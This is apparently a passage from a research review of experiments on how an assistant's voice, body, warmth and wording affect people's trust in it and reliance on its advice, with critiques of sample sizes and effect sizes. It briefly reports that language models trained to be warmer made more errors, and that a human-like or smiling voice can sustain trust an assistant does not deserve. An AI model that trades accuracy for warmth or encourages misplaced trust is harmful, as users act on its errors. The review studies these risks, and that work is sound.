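Every version used the same script, and Otto always managed the bookings. The researchers recruited 100 people for each of the eight combinations and kept 785 usable answers. Viewers rated human-likeness on the Godspeed word pairs and trust on scales from both the human and technology families.

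In a pilot, 216 listeners ranked the edited voice the least lifelike of the four, below even the Mac voice. The researchers still used it in the main study because they had checked only that listeners could tell the voices apart. In that study, 32 viewers complained that the edited voice was unclear, weird or unpleasant, so the researchers base their conclusions on the other three voices.

The table shows how much of the variation in each rating the voice and the body account for, calculated from the published test statistics. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

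| Rating | Voice | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 12.8% | 1.0% |
| Seeming alive | 8.3% | 0.2%* |
| Likeability | 2.0% | 0.1%* |
| Perceived safety | 1.1% | 0.0%* |
| Technology trust | 1.0%* | 0.3%* |
| Human trust | 0.4%* | 0.0%* |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.4%* | 0.0%* |

Viewers clearly noticed the voice, since the 12.8% corresponds to a gap of roughly 0.8 standard deviations in human-likeness between the Mac voice and the other two. The AI-generated voice was rated almost as human-like as the real man's, and one of the two statistical tests showed no difference between them.

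Trust hardly differed between the voices. The voice accounted for 0.4% of the variation in human trust, but chance alone would produce about 0.3%, so this is no sign of an effect. The result for technology trust is less clear. Its p-value (the probability of differences at least this large if the voice had no effect) was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Haresamudram and colleagues count both results as no effect, which seems right for human trust but a little hasty for technology trust.

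Seymour and Van Kleek's survey, which found a correlation of 0.31 between seeing Alexa as human and trusting it, suggests how big an effect to expect. If the correlation arose entirely because human-likeness increases trust, a rise of 0.8 standard deviations in human-likeness would raise trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the voice would account for a little over 1% of the variation in trust. The figure for technology trust is close to that, and the figure for human trust is well below it.

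Nearly 200 people heard each voice. With groups of that size, an experiment detects a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about five times in six, but a difference of 0.1 only about one time in six. A large effect of the voice on trust is therefore unlikely, while a small one could easily have escaped notice. (There is also a loose end in the paper's arithmetic. The test statistics imply 600 people in the three-voice comparison, but the group sizes add up to 590.)

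When the edited voice was included, the differences in technology trust became significant (p = 0.039). The researchers conclude that a poor voice reduces this trust. That is plausible, since people can't depend on an assistant they can't understand, but no two voices differed significantly in the follow-up tests.

Surprisingly, viewers rated the speaker as slightly more human than the robot. Haresamudram and colleagues cite a study of banking chatbots by Kim and Im that may explain this. Users in that study found a highly intelligent assistant with no body more human than one with a badly designed appearance. Without a robot's face to find fault with, listeners can imagine whatever they like behind a speaker. But Haresamudram and colleagues also cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which a physical robot with a voice seemed more human than a voice alone, so the result may depend on the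 robot.

Haresamudram and colleagues interpret the steady level of trust as support for the theory that computers are social actors. Every version of Otto could talk and complete tasks, and if those cues are enough to trigger a social response, adding more human cues would not increase trust. The experiment can show that people trusted the different voices about equally, but because every version had a voice, it cannot show whether having one increased trust.

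### Speech against text, and "I" against "the system"

In a 2024 study by Michelle Cohn and colleagues, 2,165 Americans used a simulated language model that answered either in text alone or in text and speech together. People who also heard the answers found the system more human and rated its information as more accurate. This is some of the better evidence that a voice can raise trust, at least trust in a system's accuracy.

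The same experiment varied whether the system called itself "I" or "the system". People rated the information as more accurate and less risky when the system used "I", but only in one of the contexts tested, so the result is a weak basis for a general rule about pronouns.

Cohn's result and the one about Otto are compatible. Adding speech to text may matter more than making existing speech more human. Sample size may also explain part of the difference. If Cohn's groups were about equal, more than 1,000 people used each version, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations, so a statistically significant effect could still be small. People in the speech group also both read and heard each answer, which might make it more convincing regardless of how human the voice sounded. A third group listening to an obviously robotic voice would have helped to separate the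 effect of hearing the answers from the effect of a human-sounding voice.

Speech may also protect trust when something goes wrong. Haresamudram and colleagues describe an experiment by Krantz and others in which a robot made mistakes. People's trust fell when the robot was silent, but when it could speak, their trust stayed about as high as if it had behaved perfectly. If this holds for assistants, a voice could harm users by making them slower to lose trust in an unreliable product.

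### The shape of the device

The shape of a smart speaker is also a design choice. For *The Effect of Embodied Anthropomorphism of Personal Assistants on User Perceptions*, Schneiders, Papachristos and van Berkel (2021) designed and printed three versions of an invented assistant in the same material and colour, each with four lights. The first was a plain box, which people compared to a Wi-Fi router. The second was meant to look somewhat more human, and the third more human still. One person described the third as a "box with eyes and cute tiny little arms".

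The three devices clearly differed in human-likeness. In ratings by 26 people on a scale from 1 to 9, they averaged 1.4, 5.5 and 7.7. These raters had a definition of anthropomorphism in front of them and rated all three devices, which probably widened the gaps. Participants in the main study each saw only one device.

In that study, 150 people watched six short videos in which a user asked one of the devices to switch on a light, play music or set a reminder. The device succeeded in three videos and failed in three. Schneiders and colleagues asked about intelligence and practical usefulness, which are close to the competence part of trust, but did not ask about trust itself.

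| | Plain box | Middle device | Most human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.31 | 3.73 |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.65 | 3.99 |
| Practical quality (1 to 7) | 5.79 | 5.33 | 6.15 |

The middle device scored lowest on all three ratings. It trailed the most human-like device, a small figure with arms, by about half a standard deviation on each, and these were the only significant differences between pairs. The figure scored about the same as the plain, router-like box, with a difference of less than 0.1 standard deviations in perceived intelligence.

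Schneiders and colleagues raise the possibility that the dip in the middle reflects Mori's uncanny valley, but that explanation fits poorly. Mori's dip comes just short of full human likeness, and no viewer could have mistaken any of these objects for a person. One critic of the middle device called it "fairly machine-like and inhuman", which is the opposite of the problem Mori described. People may simply have thought that device was the worst-looking of the three.

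This study is more useful than most because it included failed requests, which allow a test of disappointed expectation, the theory that people judge a failure more harshly when the device is human-like. On a scale from 0 to 100, the most human-like device scored 39 points lower when it failed than when it succeeded, and the plain box scored 31 points lower. The theory predicts a larger drop for the human-like device, but the difference between the two drops was not significant. With about 50 people per device, a study can reliably detect only differences of more than half a standard deviation, so this result neither confirms the theory nor rules it out.

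A body may also help by showing people what the assistant can do. Schneiders and colleagues cite an augmented-reality experiment by Kim and others, which compared a disembodied voice with a virtual person who gestured and one who also walked around. The virtual body made people more confident that the assistant could do things in the real room, such as turn on a light.

### Young, old, male and female voices

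Companies have mostly given their assistants a young woman's voice. If listeners apply their stereotypes about people to assistants, as they did to computers in the experiments of the 1990s, that choice could affect trust, especially on subjects where people have fixed ideas about who is an expert.

Goodman's 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Investigating How Perceived Voice Assistant Gender and Age Impact User Trust*, tested this with medical advice. The 150 participants were either 18 to 30 or at least 65 years old. They read descriptions of a patient's symptoms and heard an assistant name the likely illness and say whether to seek care immediately, make an appointment or treat it at home. Each participant heard four voices, with six cases for each voice. After each case, they rated how likely they would be to follow the advice on a scale of 1 to 7. They also rated trust on a scale of 1 to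 5.

| Voice | Trust | Would follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Younger man | 3.26 | 5.90 |
| Older woman | 3.22 | 5.76 |
| Younger woman | 3.17 | 5.68 |
| Older man | 3.16 | 5.66 |

Participants trusted the younger man's voice significantly more than the older man's or the younger woman's, but the differences were tiny. The largest was 0.10 points, or about 0.15 standard deviations. Participants trusted the male voice more than the female voice when both were younger, but slightly less when both were older. They trusted the younger voice more than the older one only when the speaker was a man. Goodman concludes that there is no consistent evidence of bias by gender or age.

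People could tell the gender of the voices, with 93% identifying each of the male voices as male, so a failure to notice gender doesn't explain the result. Age was harder to hear, which makes the test of age stereotypes weaker. The study also used only one voice for each combination of age and gender, so the younger man's small lead may be due to his age and sex or just to a pleasant voice.

Age and the type of advice mattered far more than the voice. Older participants were much readier than younger ones to follow the advice (6.07 against 5.40), although they did not trust the assistants significantly more. They were also readier to follow advice to get help at once (6.37) than advice to treat the problem at home (5.59). That gap is over three times the largest one between voices, which makes sense because wrongly ignoring urgent advice is the more dangerous mistake.

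Goodman also asked participants how similar each assistant was to themselves. Those who felt more similar to a voice trusted it more, but actually sharing its gender and age group made no significant difference. People rated similarity just after rating trust, and they may feel that a voice they like is similar to them, so the finding doesn't support making assistants sound like their owners.

### Warmth, empathy or competence

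The experiments on voices and bodies kept the assistant's words the same. A language model makes it easy to vary the manner of the answers instead. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly students, each hold 18 short typed exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0.

The researchers used hidden instructions to set the chatbot's manner. For 58 people, they varied its warmth and competence independently, each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, they varied its affective empathy, which means sharing someone's feelings, and its cognitive empathy, which means working out what someone thinks or feels. Everyone went through all nine combinations in their half of the experiment and rated the chatbot after each one.

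The table gives the change in ratings, on seven-point scales, when an instruction went from minimal to maximal.

| Instruction | Human-likeness | Trust | Perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Competence | not significant | +2.31 | +2.97 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | not significant | not significant |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 | +0.80 |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human, and competence increased people's trust in it. The paper reports effect sizes of 0.40 and 0.72, respectively, which are too small by the usual definition, the difference in ratings divided by the standard deviation. The reported figures instead match the test statistic divided by the square root of its degrees of freedom. The published standard errors imply differences of roughly 1.0 and 1.7 standard deviations of the variation within one person's ratings.

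Warmth also raised trust, but some of that increase probably came from people seeing the warm chatbot as more competent, by 0.40 points. In the competence half of the design, trust rose by about 0.78 points for each point of perceived competence (2.31 divided by 2.97). At that rate, 0.40 points of perceived competence would add 0.31 points of trust, about half of the increase from warmth. This estimate is rough because trusting a chatbot may also lead people to rate it as more competent.

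By the same calculation, the cognitive empathy instruction's 0.80-point increase in perceived competence would predict a 0.62-point increase in trust, more than the 0.50 that Kadambi and colleagues found. The instruction seems to have raised trust mainly by producing better answers. It raised ratings of cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points, less than the affective instruction did (0.46). Someone who asks for advice and gets a reply that fits their situation may well see it as competent rather than empathetic.

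Affective empathy, where the chatbot responded as if it shared people's feelings, is the clearest case of a change that made it seem more human without making people trust it more. The topic of conversation had a similar effect. People who talked about relationships or a healthy lifestyle rated the chatbot about 0.7 points more human than those who talked about biology or history, with no significant difference in trust.

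Raising warmth from minimal to medium increased trust by 0.54 points, but raising it from medium to maximal added almost nothing. Coldness seems to reduce trust, but commercial assistants are already friendly, so making them friendlier would gain little. Competence had a large effect partly because one version of the chatbot was instructed to be incompetent, and people unsurprisingly distrusted it.

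Kadambi and colleagues conclude that the most human-like systems were those that appeared both capable and kind. Their results support the claim about kindness but not the one about capability, since competence had no significant effect on human-likeness, either alone or in combination with warmth.

All of these exchanges were typed, but a voice can also convey warmth through its tone. In an earlier study, Ilaria Torre, one of the researchers on the Otto study, and her colleagues found that a "smiling" voice raised trust in an assistant and sustained it even when there was evidence that the assistant did not deserve it. Tone might therefore affect trust in a way that friendly wording does not. Researchers could test this with the new Siri, which already lets users set how expressive its voice is. They could assign the setting at random and keep the answers the same.

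### Is there an uncanny valley for voices?

The natural speech of current assistants could lower trust if people recoil from a voice that is almost human. Two large reviews are relevant, but both are mainly about things people look at.

Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables*, combined 247 results from 72 studies of the uncanny valley. The average effect was a standardised mean difference of 1.01, corrected for small samples, which is large but needs some explanation.

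Small studies reported much larger effects than large ones, which is often a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. Dropping about a quarter of the results, those that were least precise, lowered the average to 0.68. Another test found no sign that selective publication accounted for the whole effect. The results also varied widely, and only about 1% of that variation came from sampling error, so the average is a poor guide to any particular product.

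The average effect was 0.64 on the near side of the valley, where ratings fall as a machine becomes more human, and 1.34 on the far side, where ratings climb as an almost-human figure gives way to a real human. Mori's distinctive claim concerns the near side, since people could prefer humans to androids even if there were no valley. The near-side effect is also the relevant one for a company deciding whether to make a mechanical voice more natural.

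Most of the studies used faces and figures, such as photographs of robots or computer-generated heads. Distorted voices ranked fifth of ten techniques by size of effect, and Diel and colleagues list them as lacking research. Distortion is also an odd way to look for the uncanny valley, because it makes a human voice less human, and listeners who dislike the result may only be showing that they prefer clear speech.

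Of the 53 studies that Alipour and colleagues reviewed, 41 tested whether the uncanny valley affects trust. Seventeen found that it directly affected trust or something close to it, such as credibility or willingness to use the product. Twenty-four found that the effect depended on other factors or worked through them, and ten found no effect. Some studies fall into two of these groups. Only two of the 53 studies used a voice without a picture or text.

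These counts are weak evidence of how common the effect is. Alipour and colleagues accepted each study's findings as reported. They also included studies with one or two figures only if people had reacted in the expected way, so the selection partly determined the result.

The study they consider perhaps the strongest is by Mathur and Reichling, who showed people robot faces and asked how much of $100 in play money they would entrust to each robot. Both liking and the amounts entrusted dipped for the almost-human faces. In the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues, the effect for this investment game is not statistically significant, but the estimate comes from a single study and so is bound to be imprecise.

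An experiment by Dai and MacDorman with a virtual doctor is evidence against this. Their 441 participants found the computer-animated versions of the doctor eerier than the cartoon or the real man. After the consultation, eeriness made no significant difference to how competent the doctor seemed or whether people meant to follow the advice, though his bedside manner did affect their intentions. People may feel uneasy about a face and still judge the advice on other grounds.

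The little direct evidence on voices suggests that they have no uncanny valley. In 2020, Kühne and colleagues had people rate synthetic voices and found that the more human-like ones were less eerie and more likeable. The Otto experiment also bears on this, because its four voices ranged from crude to fully human. Viewers liked the edited voice least, the Mac voice more, and the AI-generated voice as much as the real man's. Liking rose with human-likeness and then levelled off, without dipping. The voice that people called weird was the one listeners had ranked least lifelike, whereas Mori's curve puts the valley near the human end.

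Testing four voices could still miss a narrow dip, and Haresamudram and colleagues did not ask about eeriness. Methodologists recommend testing at least three levels of human-likeness, and some recommend five, with separate ratings of how human and how eerie each one seems.

A clash between voice and body might cause unease even if the voice alone does not. Wagner and Schramm-Klein suggested a similar effect when a human voice is paired with mechanical behaviour. The evidence so far is against this idea. Diel and colleagues found no significant effect of pairing a human face with a synthetic voice or the reverse. In the Otto videos, giving a robot or a plastic speaker a real man's voice did not detectably reduce liking or trust. A clash that emerges over time, as when an assistant with a charming voice keeps misunderstanding simple requests, is harder to reproduce in three minutes.

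The uncanny valley is a reasonable concern for an assistant with a face but a weak one for a smart speaker, so the figure of 1.01 should not be applied to both.

### Watching someone else's assistant

Trust is a willingness to depend on something, but the people who watched Otto did not have to depend on it. They watched a stranger book a holiday successfully, and their trust was generally high whatever the voice or body. If seeing the task succeed was enough to earn their trust, the voice could have had little further effect. Voice might matter more when people are unsure whether the assistant is any good, as new owners often are.

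Haresamudram and colleagues defend the use of video by citing comparisons in which people reacted similarly to recorded and live robots. This evidence is more reassuring about first impressions than about trust, because someone watching a video loses nothing if the assistant gets the hotel wrong. Kadambi's participants did hold their own conversations, but they discussed an assigned topic and did not need to act on the replies.

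First impressions may also fade. Alipour and colleagues describe a study in which 48 people met a robot with a deliberately unsettling face. Their unease fell significantly once the robot had introduced itself, and they thought it was more competent after playing a game with it. An experiment that stops after one short clip could therefore exaggerate the effect of an odd voice, or miss effects that take weeks to develop, such as the affection some owners come to feel for a realistic voice.

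The Otto study also did not assign people to versions entirely at random. The researchers collected answers for one version at a time over two weeks, and people who sign up on a Monday morning may differ from those who sign up on a Saturday. There is no particular reason to think this altered the results, but the design cannot rule it out.

A broader problem is that studies usually use only one voice of each kind. Two voices that differ in human-likeness also differ in pitch, pace, accent and charm. Using ten human and ten synthetic voices would show whether a result holds for each kind of voice in general or only for a particular speaker. A bad recording, like the edited voice in the Otto study, would also affect the results much less.

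Detecting small effects requires far larger samples than most of these studies had. Researchers need about 1,570 people for each voice to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. An effect that small would hardly matter to one owner choosing a setting, but it might matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

Except for the investment game, these experiments also measure only what people say. Goodman's participants did not have to decide whether to go to hospital. They said they would probably follow the medical advice, with averages close to 6 out of 7, but rated their trust only slightly above the middle of its scale.

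## Experiments on following right and wrong advice

Ratings of trust do not show what people will do, so some researchers give people a task, with advice from a machine, and record what they do. If some of the advice is wrong, the researchers can also see whether a human-like voice or manner leads people into mistakes. In most of these experiments, the quality of the advice had a large effect on what people did, while human-likeness had little. But few tested anything like a voice assistant, and several were too small to rule out a moderate effect of human-likeness.

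### Rival accounts of reliance

Social cues might make people rely on an assistant more. Listeners may go along with a friendly voice because they like it. They may also take a fluent, helpful manner as a sign of competence and expect the answers to be right. Either way, they would follow more wrong answers as well as more right ones, since the voice sounds equally friendly for both.

Another possibility is that human-like cues matter mainly after the assistant makes an error. People make allowances for other people's mistakes but may conclude from one bad answer that a machine is broken. If so, they would keep relying on a human-like assistant for longer than on a machine-like one after an error, which researchers call trust resilience. This helps users if the error was rare but harms them if the assistant has become unreliable.

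Human-like cues might also reduce reliance. A human-like assistant may raise expectations it fails to meet, so that each error reduces trust more. Or it may seem as fallible as a person. Someone who expects a computer to be better at arithmetic than they are might listen less to one that sounds like a colleague, even before it makes a mistake.

These accounts disagree mostly about errors, so an experiment with a faultless assistant cannot decide between them.

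### A car called Iris

In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could steer and control its own speed, and an experimenter explained its features from a script. A third group had the same self-driving car, but the researchers named it Iris, presented it as female and played a recorded human voice reading much the same script. On the second drive, another car pulled out and hit each participant's car. The researchers designed the crash so that hardly anyone could avoid it.

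People thought Iris had more of a mind than the nameless self-driving car, by 0.65 standard deviations. They did not like it significantly more or say they trusted it significantly more. But the Iris group reacted more calmly to the crash, by 0.68 standard deviations on a measure in which Waytz and colleagues combined the rise in each person's heart rate with how startled the person looked on video. The Iris group also blamed their car less for the crash.

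The researchers count this calm as behavioural trust, but being calm is different from relying on a machine. Participants never had to decide whether to follow wrong advice from Iris, and the other driver caused the crash. A pleasant voice might relax people without making them more willing to hand over control. Heart rate and startle were also only weakly correlated (0.28).

Waytz and colleagues argue that people trusted Iris because the car seemed to have a mind. But their analysis treats the three cars as equal steps on one scale, and going from an ordinary car to a self-driving one changed the ratings of mind far more (1.44 standard deviations) than adding the name and voice did. Much of the link between mind and trust may therefore come from the car's ability to drive. The ratings also came from the self-driving car questionnaire, whose statements Moussawi and Koufaris later discarded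 because they were about intelligence.

### What people say and what they do

In *More human-likeness, more trust?* (Kulms and Kopp, 2019), people played a puzzle game with an adviser that was a computer, a virtual figure or a human. Some got good advice and others got a mix of good and bad. Participants reported more trust in the more human-like advisers, but only the quality of the advice affected whether they took it. Some later accounts say the human-like advisers also influenced behaviour more, which contradicts Kulms and Kopp's own summary. The experiment varied the whole adviser, so it does not isolate the effect of a voice.

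An older experiment by Lee and Nass found an even sharper split between trust ratings and conformity. According to *Mobile Health Interventions*, students saw the opinions of up to four fictional participants, shown as text boxes, stick figures or animated characters. They rated the animated characters the most trustworthy and competent, but conformed most to the text boxes.

In two experiments in the thesis *Do not fear your robot overlords*, people watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading witness statement, supposedly by a robot that looked human, mechanical or in between. The robot's appearance did not affect how much the statement misled them, even when the researcher drew attention to how much they trusted it.

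*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) reviews earlier experiments on human-like features. In one, young people relied more on a medical phone app when it showed a photograph of a young female doctor, but older people did not. In others, with a bomb-disposal robot, a drone that looked for potholes and an industrial robot, human-like features had no effect on what people did.

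Perceived warmth may influence people's behaviour when it comes from what a machine does rather than how it looks or sounds. In *A social cognition perspective on human–computer trust* (2018), Kulms and Kopp found that people saw a computer partner as warmer when it behaved unselfishly, and that this perceived warmth helped to explain whether they acted as if they trusted it. Getting a smart speaker to behave unselfishly, for example by recommending the cheaper batteries, would be harder than giving it a friendly tone.

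### A human voice with false clues

The experiment closest to the question about voice assistants independently varied how human the voice sounded and whether its advice was true. Westby, Radke and colleagues, in *How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams*, divided 69 people into 20 teams, which met by video call to solve a puzzle about cursed treasure chests. Over 40 minutes, an audio-only assistant called the Puzzle Master gave each team six clues. Half the teams got true clues and half got false ones, such as a hint to look at the size of the gems when their spacing was what mattered. The voice was either an actor's or obviously robotic.

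The table compares the average ratings in three of the groups with those in the group that heard false clues in a robotic voice. The human-likeness score is the sum of five answers and ranges from 5 to 25. The trust score is the sum of six and ranges from 6 to 30.

| Voice and clues | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Human voice, false clues | +2.5 | +1.9 |
| Robotic voice, true clues | +3.5 | +15.6 |
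| Human voice, true clues | +1.2 | +14.3 |

True clues raised trust by about 60% of the scale's range, while the voice made no significant difference. The clues' effect was so large partly because several of the trust questions asked whether the clues were any good, and people given false clues correctly said they weren't.

True clues raised the robotic voice's human-likeness ratings and lowered the human voice's. Westby and colleagues suggest that people expected a human-sounding partner to struggle with the puzzle as they did, and a robotic one to know the answers. This explanation fits the idea that human-likeness makes an assistant seem fallible, but if people did expect less of the human voice, they did not report trusting it less.

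No one recorded whether a team acted on a particular clue, so the best evidence about reliance is how far the teams got. After 30 minutes, teams with true clues had passed 1.4 more of the puzzle's seven milestones than teams with false ones. By the end the gap was no longer significant, and several misled teams had caught up quickly once they realised the clues were bad. Teams with a human voice passed 0.2 fewer milestones than those with a robotic one, give or take about 1.1. A human voice could therefore have done almost as much harm as false clues without being detected. Only five teams heard false clues in a human voice, the case that matters most for overreliance.

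Westby and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people accepted suggestions more readily from a human voice than from a robotic one. The results may be compatible, since after 40 minutes of clues a team has better evidence for judging the assistant's advice than how it sounds. If so, the voice would matter most when people never get to check the answers.

### When a good adviser starts to fail

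*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) provides the main evidence for trust resilience. In three experiments, a computer, an avatar or a human gave participants advice that gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less for the more human-like advisers, especially when participants were uncertain. When the advisers responded to their errors in a human-like way, for instance by apologising, most of the difference in trust between them disappeared. The researchers describe resilience as a strength, but the advice was getting worse, so participants who kept trusting it were making a mistake.

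Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024) repeated the test in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, adding a smart speaker to the advisers. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. After each guess, they heard or saw a recommendation, rated their trust and gave a final answer. The recommendations came from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and the share of correct recommendations fell in stages from 100% to zero. Trust fell differently for different advisers, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Each participant met all four advisers, which makes differences between them easier to detect, so the result is evidence against a large resilience effect.

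People may give up on a bad adviser sooner if it is a human than if it is a machine. In *Advice Taking from Humans and Machines*, 24 people received good and bad advice during brain scans, with half advised by a human and half by a machine. In the second half of the task, the group with the human adviser used bad advice less than the group with the machine. The experiment was very small, and ten people who had no adviser did better than either group.

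De Visser also worked on an experiment whose results count against resilience. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026), 50 men talked to Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact for half of the men and stayed still for the rest. In one task, participants imagined being stranded on an island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper then argued for a different one. In another, they ranked five paintings and could change the order after hearing Pepper's opinion.

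In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the robot Pepper behaved well in the first two rounds. In the third, it interrupted people, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with illogical reasons. Its influence over their decisions fell by more than half, and their stated trust in both versions of the robot dropped sharply.

The researchers conclude that expressiveness can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust", but their evidence is mostly indirect. In *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (2026), Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues write that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not Pepper was expressive, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. In the expressive group, two regions at the front of the brain became more closely coordinated. This coordination predicted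 higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, which in turn predicted lower trust and less influence. These correlations come from an exploratory analysis of about 25 men.

The errors were also more a matter of rudeness than of wrong information, since ranking five paintings has no correct answer. People may well take an interruption more personally from a robot that has been looking them in the eye, but a smart speaker giving the wrong train time is a different kind of failure. Schneiders and colleagues tested simple failures of that kind, but their experiment was too small to show whether they damage trust more when the device is human-like.

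### Greetings and confident wording

With language models, researchers can change a few words and leave everything else the same. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Rel-A.I.*, designed a text-only trivia game to measure how much people rely on a model's answers. Players see a question and only the start of the model's reply, such as "I'm certain it's…". They then choose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up later. If they rely on it, they gain a point if it is right and lose one if it is wrong. They get no points for looking it up.

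In one version, 50 people played with two agents that expressed the same levels of confidence, but one began half its replies with a greeting. The table shows how much, in per cent, each greeting changed people's ratings and reliance. The asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| Greeting | Warmth | Competence | Human-likeness | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm happy to help!" | +49.2 | +7.3 | +15.3 | +2.9 |
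| "I'm glad you're interested in geography!" | +44.8 | +15.3 | +4.4 | +2.5 |
| "I can assist you with that." | +12.7 | +4.8 | −8.0 | +1.7 |
| "Thank you for the question!" | +33.8 | +10.4 | +6.0 | +1.1 |
| "I'm here to help." | +25.5 | +2.8 | +5.3 | +0.1* |

On average, greetings raised warmth by 33% but reliance by only 1.7%. "I can assist you with that" made the agent seem less human but still slightly increased reliance, so a greeting can increase reliance without making the agent seem more human.

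Zhou and colleagues also report that people relied 30% more on agents they saw as more competent. This figure compares players with different opinions of the greeting agent and does not measure the effect of a greeting. When the researchers analysed warmth, competence and human-likeness together, competence was the most closely related to reliance. However, players gave these ratings after the game, so relying on an agent 20 times may have led them to rate it as more competent.

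Other features of the game mattered much more. On college mathematics questions, players relied on 90% of answers that began with a confident phrase and 15% of those that began with a doubtful one. The subject had a moderate effect, as players relied on 83% of the confident answers about law. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people still think of computers as good at calculation. Many players presumably based their decision on whether the answer sounded certain and barely noticed the greeting.

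Players never saw the answers, so the game cannot show whether a greeting makes people accept more wrong answers. They also had no chance to learn that an agent was unreliable. Their scores did not affect their pay, and they were probably less careful than someone asking about a medicine would be.

### Why simulated users may mislead

An experiment like this needs a new group of people for every version of an assistant, so having language models play the users would be cheaper. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested this idea on the part of *Rel-A.I.* that varied the subject of the questions. They gave the same 90 questions to several openly available models and compared the models' choices with the 15 reliance rates that Zhou and colleagues published, one for each combination of five subjects and three levels of confidence.

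The closest model's estimates differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points, whereas assuming no differences would have been off by only 4.6. The researchers calculated that repeating the experiment with new people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

The smallest model looked up every answer. Another accepted 83% of the mathematics answers that began with a doubtful phrase, while people accepted 15%. A larger model put the 15 rates in roughly the right order but greatly exaggerated some of the gaps. For confident answers, its rates for mathematics and law differed by 53 points, compared with 7 for people. Giving the models different personalities brought one of them closer to the human rates but made its differences between subject areas less like those of people. The order of the two options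 also changed the results.

Wang and Hu also added "I'm happy to help!" to the replies, which raised the models' reliance by 0 to 9 points. They could not compare this with the human result because Zhou and colleagues had not released the details of the greeting trials. Wang and Hu did not test the leading commercial models, which may simulate users better. For now, a company's finding that a friendlier manner has no effect on simulated users is little evidence about how it affects real users.

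### When warmth makes the answers worse

The experiments above vary manner and accuracy separately, but in a real product the two may be linked. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reported in 2025 that language models trained to be warmer made more errors than the original models. They studied written answers and did not test whether people followed the incorrect ones.

The finding matters even if warmth has no effect on reliance. In a hypothetical case, suppose users follow 80% of an assistant's answers, right or wrong. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, they act on 8 errors. If training for warmth raises the number of wrong answers to 15, they act on 12, although their trust and overreliance rate have not changed. An experiment that gives a warm and a cold assistant the same script would not detect this harm.

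### How the accounts fare

| Account | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Liking increases reliance | Unselfish behaviour seemed warm and increased trusting behaviour (Kulms and Kopp, 2018) | Greetings greatly increased warmth but hardly changed reliance (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Seeming competent increases reliance | Perceived competence was closely related to reliance (Zhou and colleagues) | A human voice did not make an assistant seem more intelligent (Westby and colleagues) |
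| Human-likeness protects trust after errors | Trust in human-like advisers fell more slowly (de Visser and colleagues) | A replication found little sign of this (Hapsari and colleagues) |
| High expectations make errors costlier | Brain and hormone responses differed for an expressive robot (Topoglu and colleagues) | Trust dropped sharply for the motionless robot too |
| Seeming fallible reduces reliance | People conformed most to plain text boxes (Lee and Nass) | Human-like advisers had no less influence (Kulms and Kopp, 2019) |

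The competence account has the best support, and it agrees with the chatbot experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, where instructions to be competent increased trust far more than instructions to be warm. The evidence against it in the table concerns whether a human voice makes an assistant seem competent, not whether seeming competent increases reliance. The two accounts of what happens after errors could both be right for different errors. People may forgive a human-like adviser for a wrong guess but resent it for interrupting, though no experiment here compared the two.

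### Tests of remedies

If human-likeness causes overreliance, one remedy might be to have the assistant announce that it is a machine. The small brain-scanning experiment is the nearest test of this, and it suggests that the announcement could backfire, since people kept using bad advice from a machine for longer than bad advice from a human. Telling people how often the machine is right may be more useful. Westby and colleagues describe an experiment by Yin and others in which people considered both the accuracy the researchers claimed for a model and the accuracy they saw for themselves, so a high claim did not preserve their trust in a model that kept making mistakes.

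Teams whose Puzzle Master had a robotic voice did not do significantly better against false clues than teams whose Puzzle Master sounded human, although the experiment could have missed a fair-sized benefit.

Voicing uncertainty has the best results. Carter and colleagues asked 98 students to identify ships through a simulated periscope, with spoken advice from a system called SAM. The advice was right exactly half the time, always in clear weather and never in fog. Students saw either a humanoid robot or a camera lens on the screen, and heard one of three voices. The first was a monotone. The second rose and fell at random, as if SAM were sometimes asking a question. The third used the same tones but rose only on the wrong part of the answer.

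Students thought both of the varied voices, which rose naturally, sounded more human than the monotone. But only the voice whose tone carried information improved their trust, their confidence in the advice they accepted and their ability to tell when to accept it. The humanoid robot seemed more human than the lens but had no effect on any of these.

SAM's tone identified every error, so a student who noticed the pattern could have caught them all. That advantage is unrealistic, because real assistants are sometimes confidently wrong. A confident tone could make students more likely to follow a wrong answer. Researchers could test this by making SAM's tone match the accuracy of its answers only 80% of the time.

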